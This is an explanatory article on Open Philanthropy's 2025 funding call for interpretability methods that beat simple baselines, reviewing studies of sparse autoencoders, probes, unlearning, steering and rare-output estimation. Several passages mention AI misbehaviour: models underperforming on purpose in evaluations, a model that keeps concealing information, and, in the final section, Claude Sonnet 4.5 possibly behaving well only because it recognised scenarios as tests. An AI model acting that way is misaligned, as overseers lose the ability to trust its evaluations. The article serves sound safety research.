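# Useful interpretability: Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for white-box methods that beat baselines

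## What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside, meaning which numbers they compute between input and output and what those numbers represent. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, offered money to researchers who would put that knowledge to practical use. Applicants who proposed using a model's internals for a task had to test their method against the strongest alternatives, including ones as simple as a better prompt.

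A white-box method reads or changes a model's internal activations or weights. A black-box method works without examining them, and Open Philanthropy counted prompting and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) as black-box. A baseline is the best simpler or standard method for the same task, which a new method has to beat. The safety researcher Stephen Casper had argued earlier that interpretability should aim to be useful. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) described real-world applications as limited so far, with few known cases in which interpretability beat black-box methods.

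The budget was roughly $40 million over five months, for 21 areas of technical AI safety, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants had until 15 April 2025 to send a 300-word expression of interest, though the form stayed open until 15 July for people revising an earlier submission and for a few latecomers. Most grants would fall between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 areas as favourites. "Applications of white-box techniques" was one, and it was the only starred area among the seven on model transparency. Building toy models and finding better internal representations, which are more typical interpretability projects, got no star. (The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year to reflect its growing number of donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).)

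### Activations, probes, autoencoders and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Geometrically, an activation is an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The tools below all assume that some directions in this space correspond to things people have names for, such as French text or a false statement.

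A linear probe looks for one such property. The researcher collects activations from labelled examples, say true and false statements, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for activations *x* of one kind and negative for the other. Probes take very little compute to train and run, but someone has to choose the property in advance and label the examples.

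A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In its standard form it has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation *x* into a longer list *f*, with one entry for each item in the dictionary. These items are the SAE's latents. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents can stay switched off. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its entry in *f*, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents:

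$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Suppose activations have just two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions with constants −4, −5 and −0.1, and the decoder's constant is zero. For *x* = (3, 4) the encoder computes −1, −1 and 4.9, and ReLU leaves *f* = (0, 0, 4.9). The reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), so the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.49 and the loss is 0.50. The first two latents could have rebuilt (3, 4) perfectly with entries of 3 and 4, but the penalty alone would then have been 0.70. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards the single latent that nearly fits. (Each direction must keep a length of one, or the SAE could dodge the penalty by using tiny entries and enormous directions.)

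The loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. Researchers work out afterwards what a latent responds to, usually by reading the text that activates it most, and they hope that it matches one understandable concept. The match may not be good enough to be useful, and in later comparisons simple probes mostly did better than SAEs.

Steering changes activations while the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of a direction *d*, so that *x* becomes $x + \alpha d$. In the example above, steering with the third latent at α = 2 moves (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6), and the later layers use the new activations. The direction can come from an SAE latent or from something much simpler, such as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples.

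### The terms for this area

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, gives six kinds of job for white-box methods:

- Steering a model's behaviour, above all where prompting and fine-tuning fail. One candidate was a model that "doubles down", meaning that it goes on concealing information after someone asks it directly.
- Eliciting capabilities, so that a safety evaluation measures the most a model can do, even if the model is underperforming on purpose.
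- Finding adversarial inputs, for example by working out from the internals why some jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) succeed better than others.
- Unlearning, which means removing a piece of knowledge so thoroughly that an attacker who holds the weights cannot recover it.
- Designing probes that are more useful, or that still work on data of a different kind from their training data.
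- Estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary sampling.

The area's only eligibility criterion was that projects compare the strongest white-box and black-box baselines available for their task. Both are needed because an SAE method might beat a prompt but lose to a plain steering vector, which would show that looking inside the model helped but the SAE did not. Open Philanthropy also wanted steering projects to state their objective and their affordances, meaning the data and model access the researchers may use. Without these details, it is easy to make an unfair comparison by accident, such as between a probe trained on 10,000 labelled examples and a prompt with none. Under the neighbouring area on activation monitoring, the funder said the proper baseline was the model itself, fine-tuned on the same labels to act as a classifier.

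Open Philanthropy also allowed for combined methods, noting that a mixture of white-box and black-box methods might beat either kind alone. Suppose a prompted monitor misses 20% of a model's bad actions and a probe misses 40%. If their misses are independent, raising an alarm whenever either one flags an action misses only 8%. But false alarms also add up, so two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless actions together flag about 2%. The combination should therefore be compared with a prompted monitor set loose enough to flag 2% of harmless actions by itself, which may miss fewer than 20% of the bad ones.

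Open Philanthropy also favored, but did not require, projects whose metrics could become reproducible benchmarks and projects that investigate failure. It expected many of the goals on its list to be out of reach because current techniques did not describe models faithfully enough, and it was willing to fund a good explanation of why.

### Steering against bias

One of Open Philanthropy's precedents was Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), in which Esin Durmus and colleagues tried to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Out of millions of SAE latents, they chose 29 related to bias and politics and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's scores on two knowledge tests held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. Steering within the range sometimes reduced bias. For example, turning a latent for multiple perspectives up to 5 lowered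 the overall bias score on BBQ, a benchmark for biased answers, by about 3%, and the age-bias score by 17%.

Other effects were hard to guess from the latents' labels. Moving "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a latent specifically about immigration. The Anthropic team explains that they had picked latents by the text that activates them, which doesn't necessarily predict how the latents affect the output.

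Open Philanthropy summarised the study as one in which steering for less bias did not outperform prompt engineering, but the evidence for that is thinner than the summary suggests. The comparison, in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus 2024), does not use the bias benchmark. The team wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, each giving the model an opinion, and counted how often it then chose anti-abortion or anti-immigration answers. The abortion prompts moved the anti-abortion share between 12.8% and 83.0%, a wider swing than the 50% the team reported for the anti-abortion latent. However, the prompts were no more precise than steering. They also moved the anti-immigration share between 16.3% and 51.45%, and the "strongly anti-abortion" prompt produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the milder version. Durmus and colleagues judged the comparison "not clear-cut".

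This precedent mostly shows what was missing by the funder's criterion. A fair comparison would use prompts written to reduce bias and score them on BBQ. It would also put as much effort into finding a good prompt as the team put into trying 29 latents at many strengths, and check whether either approach damages the model's general knowledge.

### Estimating rare outputs

The funder's other main precedent, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), is much tidier. It studies how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to measure by sampling. A failure that happens once in a hundred million inputs will almost never appear in testing, but a widely used model may receive that many inputs quickly.

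The researchers tested the estimation methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish words. The rare event was the model picking one particular token as its next. For each model and kind of input, they selected 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they knew from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each method then got only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so few that naive sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

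Importance sampling, which Open Philanthropy classed as the black-box side, draws inputs from an altered distribution *q* that makes the event common, and then corrects for the alteration:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here *p* is the original distribution, *M*(*x*) is the model's output and *t* is the target token. If *q* makes an input 1,000 times more likely than *p* does, a hit on that input has a weight of 1/1,000.

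Activation extrapolation, the white-box approach, doesn't require finding an input that produces the target token. The best version splits each recorded final-layer activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent. This turns *n* real activations into *n*² synthetic ones, so 65,536 samples could in principle cover events as rare as one in a billion. The estimate is the share of synthetic activations that would yield the target token.

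Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling, and both beat the recombination method, which in turn beat a simple bell-curve fit that hardly improved on naive sampling. All the methods had the same budget and were scored against a known right answer, and the team finalised them on four of the input types before testing on the other four. This is close to an ideal example of what the funder wanted, although the "black-box" label is loose, because both forms of importance sampling use gradients computed through the model, which requires access to its weights. The main difference is that importance sampling searches for inputs, while the recombination method and the bell-curve fit model activations.

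Wu and Hilton still saw reasons to pursue activation extrapolation, even though importance sampling beat it. Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which sometimes can't be done. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They also pointed out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whereas activation extrapolation could offer a new way to make rare failures rarer.

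Later work showed that the ranking depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton used a loss that is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first rescaled each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced it with a loss that can handle zeros and dropped the rescaling. They also added a new white-box method that reaches a rare event through a chain of easier ones: if a tenth of the samples survive each stage, eight stages reach a probability of one in a hundred million. When the loss treated over- and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the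 two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method beat the new one because it tends to overestimate. A fair comparison therefore has to decide first which errors are worse.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the kind of mixture the funder had in mind to the same problem. They steered models towards harmful answers and used importance sampling to correct the resulting estimates, which matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

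### An objection, and the grants

When the call came out, one safety researcher welcomed it in the online discussion but regretted how little of it dealt with alignment itself, meaning how to build a system that does what its developer intended. The researcher thought only one area, alternatives to adversarial training, addressed that directly, and that most of the rest was evaluation or basic science that might help later. A second researcher replied that AI companies would adopt the missing kinds of work anyway if they made models more capable, and would ignore them if they did not. The second researcher later conceded being at least somewhat wrong. The first granted that much of the missing work needs near-frontier models and a lot of computing power, which suits companies better than the academics and non-profits who might apply for grants.

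The objection only partly applies to the white-box area, because steering and unlearning change what a model does. But a project could meet the eligibility criterion by beating a prompt on a narrow task, without showing that the method would help build a system with the right aims.

No public list shows which grants came out of this area. Open Philanthropy's grant database files awards under broad headings, and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" covers both $70,000 for improving a mathematics benchmark and $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford. Two awards fit the subject, though it is unclear whether either came through the 2025 call. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* records $743,500 in April 2025 for interpretability work led by Christopher Potts. Its *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* records $499,597 over three years for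 Emma Pierson, who had earlier used SAEs to find what in a restaurant review predicts its star rating.

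## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes and other simple tools

When the call went out, SAEs had been the most fashionable tool in interpretability for over a year, but few studies had compared them with a strong baseline on a practical task. Several did so in 2025 and 2026. SAEs lost most of the comparisons on detecting concepts and did better on unlearning.

### Detecting harmful requests

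In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task where SAEs should have an advantage. They chose harmful-intent detection, which means judging from a model's activations whether the user wants help with something harmful. Jailbreaks make this harder by disguising the request. The researchers labelled these requests harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

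An ordinary linear probe can put some weight on every number in the activation, so it can pick up many faint spurious cues, which are patterns that correlate with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents. The team hypothesized that if those latents matched real concepts, such as danger or violence, the sparse probe would ignore most spurious cues and hold up better on unfamiliar data.

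The probes use activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, an open-weight chat model from Google. The team had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

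The metric was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, then five of the six harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which is convenient for comparing probes but can hide a practical problem. If new data raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off more often.

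The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Probes on around 20 latents could, and they were nearly perfect on the validation data but distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. They wondered whether the SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, since their training text came from the model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations helped, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

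Part of the problem is that SAEs discard information that matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation *x*, which should make no difference if the reconstruction keeps everything relevant. The AUROC fell by 0.0018 on in-distribution test data, but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that the probe misorders one in 20 pairs of positive and negative examples, rather than one in 1,000.

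Smith and colleagues had several other explanations for the sparse probes' failure, and guessed that a mixture was at work:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. It could also just be a fuzzy notion that depends on the labellers' values, although then it is surprising that linear probes generalise so well.
- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely.
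- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
- Latents may capture spurious cues just as well as real ones, which would give a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

Better SAE training could fix imprecise or missing latents, but it would not help if harmful intent has no short description. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and in hindsight the team was unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe here. Still, the team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this experiment and other negative results, including those from the steering benchmark AxBench.

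### The same question on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might have been a bad task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each probe, they fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

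Someone who trains many SAE probes and reports the one with the best test score will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues took a "quiver" of methods, picked the one that did best on validation data for each task, and then used it on the test data. They did this with the baselines alone and again with SAE probes added to the quiver. The difference in test AUROC measures what SAEs contribute. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

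The researchers had expected little benefit with plentiful data, so they moved on to settings where an ordinary probe might struggle:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, where positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped.
- Shifted inputs, in eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

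With scarce or unbalanced data, the procedure picked SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks, but the average score didn't improve. With wrong labels or shifted inputs, validation data would mislead the practitioner, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows that an understandable latent can still be the wrong one. A latent that appeared to represent exactly that phrase had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description was accurate for the examples people had looked at but too broad for other text.

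There was one setting where SAEs seemed to gain ground. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that draw on every token of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all the tokens, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the baselines still saw only the last token. The team therefore built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt:

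$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token *t*. The learned vector *q* sets how much each token counts, and *v*, also learned, scores each token. When this "attention-pooled" probe was included among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that another favourable result for SAE classifiers also came from a comparison with last-token baselines. They caution that baselines may not explain the whole disagreement, since the studies also differ in other ways.

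Nobody knows the true concepts inside a real language model, so noisy datasets might account for some of the gap. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem with artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Noise in language datasets can't explain this difference, but the probes' advantage is unsurprising because they had labels for every feature and the SAEs had none.

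*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose activations have two numbers, and three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A probe could flag the third concept when the two numbers add up to more than 1.2. This works if each concept appears alone at strength 1, since the sums are 1, 1 and 1.4. But if the first two concepts appear together, the sum is 2, so the probe wrongly flags the third. Every linear probe that gets the three single concepts right makes this mistake. DeepMind's 0.999 is therefore good evidence about the new jailbreaks it used, but weaker evidence about other kinds of novelty.

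### Finding faults in datasets

SAEs were more helpful for checking the data. While looking at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the DeepMind team found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar cues before the main comparison, so the linear probes benefited from a clean-up that the SAEs had made possible.

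Kantamneni and colleagues also found labelling errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. One latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar was often active on sentences labelled "grammatical", and many of these were in fact ungrammatical. The team then took the majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences, and it differed from the label for 25% of them. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a punctuation latent led the team to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

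An ordinary logistic regression probe could find both problems. On CoLA, it flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. For the AI texts, the team ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it again responded most to punctuation. But on the sentences with wrong labels, the SAE's grammar latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, which had learned from those labels. In a post about the study, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels added that using the SAE was much easier in practice, because public tools already describe the latents. They also thought that the probe method could miss the second or third strongest cue.

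### Unlearning

Most of the unlearning studies use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in areas such as biosecurity. The usual baseline is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text produces activations in a fixed random direction, while activations on other text stay roughly the same.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) did not change the model's weights. They looked for latents that were often active on hazardous biology text but rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to a fixed negative value whenever they became active. Setting them to zero had no useful effect. When asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, the model was over 99% confident in the right answer. After the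 researchers set a latent for evolution and adaptation to about −20, it was over 99% confident in a wrong one. Side effects at that strength were very small.

Removing many topics at once took 10 or more latents and caused more side effects. For a similar amount of forgetting, the SAE method hurt the model's performance on unrelated questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, more than RMU did, but it appeared to do less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs, or the methods for using them, would have to improve to compete with fine-tuning.

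Three studies from 2025 changed how sparse autoencoders are used for unlearning. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) changed a latent associated with refusals when hazardous latents activated. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) addressed the fact that hazardous latents sometimes activate on harmless text. Their method measures the share of a prompt's tokens that activate at least one such latent, and intervenes only if that share is higher than in 95% of harmless texts. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model's weights to suppress the chosen latents on hazardous text, with a penalty for changing the activations on harmless text.

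| Study | Accuracy on hazardous biology, SAE / RMU (lower is better) | Accuracy on knowledge to keep, SAE / RMU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | 27.2% / 31.5% | 53.5% / 58.3% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 29.6% / 50.0% | 99.3% / 99.5% |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% / 34.5% | 74.1% / 67.8% |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 29.7% / 27.8% | 54.5% / 48.8% |

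Numbers are comparable only within a row. Muhamed and colleagues, for instance, used only questions that the original model always answered correctly, so its score started at 100%, and they chose settings for each method that kept at least 99% of the model's general knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on the hazardous questions. Khoriaty and colleagues' method removes more hazardous knowledge than RMU but also loses some general knowledge, so the two are roughly tied. The other two studies are more favorable to SAEs, and Farrell and colleagues' conclusion looks out of date for this benchmark.

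It is less clear that these methods meet Open Philanthropy's standard, which requires unlearning to hold up against an attacker who has the model's weights. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can switch off an intervention that runs alongside the model. The method in *CRISP* does change the weights, but it was tested on question answering and the quality of the model's writing, not on whether an attacker could train the knowledge back in. Muhamed and colleagues' method works largely by classifying prompts, which linear probes are good at, but none of their six baselines used a linear probe to decide when to intervene.

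### SAEBench and its audit

People who designed new SAEs had mostly judged them by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. This can be misleading. An SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent at a time, and explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a project with a grant from Open Philanthropy, offered eight measures in four groups instead:

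- **Concept detection** covers how well one or a few latents identify a known concept, and whether a latent has strange gaps. A latent for words starting with S might miss 5% of them because more specific latents have absorbed those cases.
- **Interpretability** is how well a language model can predict when a latent will be active from a description of it.
- **Reconstruction** is how well the original model still predicts text when $\hat{x}$ replaces *x*.
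- **Disentanglement** is whether changing some latents changes only one thing. One test, RAVEL, tries to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. Another is unlearning with Farrell and colleagues' method. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes latents tied to an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and checks whether the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents tied to one class and checks that only the probe for that class suffers.

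Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from general to specific, were slightly worse at reconstruction but scored best on five of the eight measures. Their benchmark mainly compares SAEs with one another, and simple baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

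*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, repeated the tests with different random seeds, followed the scores through training, and compared them with the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data. SCR and TPP failed. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On the synthetic data, SCR at its standard setting ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP.

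The most reliable measure was a probing test that SAEBench added after publication, based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Its scores varied by about 0.2% between seeds, compared with 23% for TPP with 50 latents. But even this test was poor at distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Of 34 scores that Chanin tried on four variants of one design, only seven distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

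### Random baselines

A reliable measure can still be too easy to do well on. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how well SAEs score when they are prevented from learning properly. One version had fixed random dictionary directions, another had a random encoder, and a third could move its directions only a limited distance from a random start. At their best, these handicapped SAEs scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), single-latent probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

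The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point *r*, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That allows a direction of $0.8r + 0.6u$, where *u* is any direction perpendicular to *r*. This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with *u*, whereas a random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically has a cosine of about 0.02. An SAE with completely fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a normal SAE. On single-latent probing, though, the fixed version matched the normal SAE at some settings, which is a more serious problem for that test.

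Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

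Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Other synthetic tests also suggest that how well SAEs recover true features depends heavily on the set-up. In an experiment with 128 features, cited in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. In Chanin's audit, the directions of trained SAEs had an average cosine between 0.56 and 0.79 with their matched true features. Neither result explains why SAEs with random parts score so well on a real model, where there are no known features to check against.

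## Steering and auditing models, compared with prompting

An SAE that recovers few of a model's true features could still contain some latents that control the model well. Steering experiments directly test whether it does.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning, linear probes and several kinds of steering vector on two tasks. In concept detection, a method must use a model's activations to determine whether a text contains a given concept. In steering, it must make the model include the concept in its answer to an ordinary request, such as by mentioning baseball in a poem. The prompting baseline adds an instruction to include the concept, written by a second language model, before the request.

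Another language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it includes the concept (*c*), whether it follows the request (*i*) and whether it is fluent (*f*). The overall rating is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{rating} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The rating is the harmonic mean of three grades, so grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. It is deliberately strict, and any zero makes the whole rating zero. When asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China wrote a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for following the request, so its rating was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about excessive drinking, and its rating was 1.5.

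On steering, prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA (a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights) averaged 0.615, and SAEs averaged 0.165. The lowest possible rating above zero is 1, so the SAE average means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers got zero. On detection, simple methods such as the difference between average activations did best, and SAEs were again uncompetitive. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose the SAE latent for each concept, but this did not improve steering.

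SAEs also did badly at controlling which language a model answers in. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, CLaS-Bench, on which a plain difference of average activations scored 84.5 and the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two tests used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

### A partial rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs because it relied on a language model's poor descriptions of the latents. They instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball".

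The method treats each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag if the latent is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. It scores how well every latent predicts every tag, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, the penalty for a false alarm is about ten times the penalty for a miss. The method excludes tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that appear to have little influence on the model's output. The steering test uses the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

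To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen fix the chosen latent at a strength α and leave everything else in the activation alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the latent's normal value is $f_j$ and its direction is $d_j$, the new activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j$$

The steering strength for each pair was chosen from 20 options by cross-validation, with some prompts used to choose the strength and others to score it. On Gemma 2 9B, several forms of SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained below prompting.

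This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is not like for like. AxBench starts with a concept and requires the method to find a way to steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with a large pool of latents and tags and keep the pairs that match best, so they never test a concept that has no good latent. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Their tags seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have done better if they had trained it on the same tags.

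Tuning the steering strength for each latent probably matters less than selecting the right latents. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The latents that the new method picked steered better than random ones, even with their original descriptions.

The grader also makes mistakes. One model steered towards "training" drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the grader gave it 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear bias against steering when they compared the grader with a small group of Danish students. Their method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so the result may depend on the model or its SAEs.

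They also point out that prompting has an advantage on this task because developers train models to follow instructions, and they describe steering as a kind of controlled damage. These are good reasons to use a prompt for something like a poem about baseball. Steering has a better chance of beating prompting where an instruction would not work.

### Making a model less aware of tests

One of the safety tests Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 used 100 invented scenarios designed to make the model misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. But over 80% of Sonnet 4.5's answers included a comment that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

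Prompting is an awkward way to reduce a model's test awareness, since assuring the model that a scenario is real may make the scenario look more suspicious. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes steering instead. The researchers collected 14 directions that seemed related to test awareness and steered the model away from each one separately, at every token. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. One, for example, was the activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation on "The following is a real scenario".

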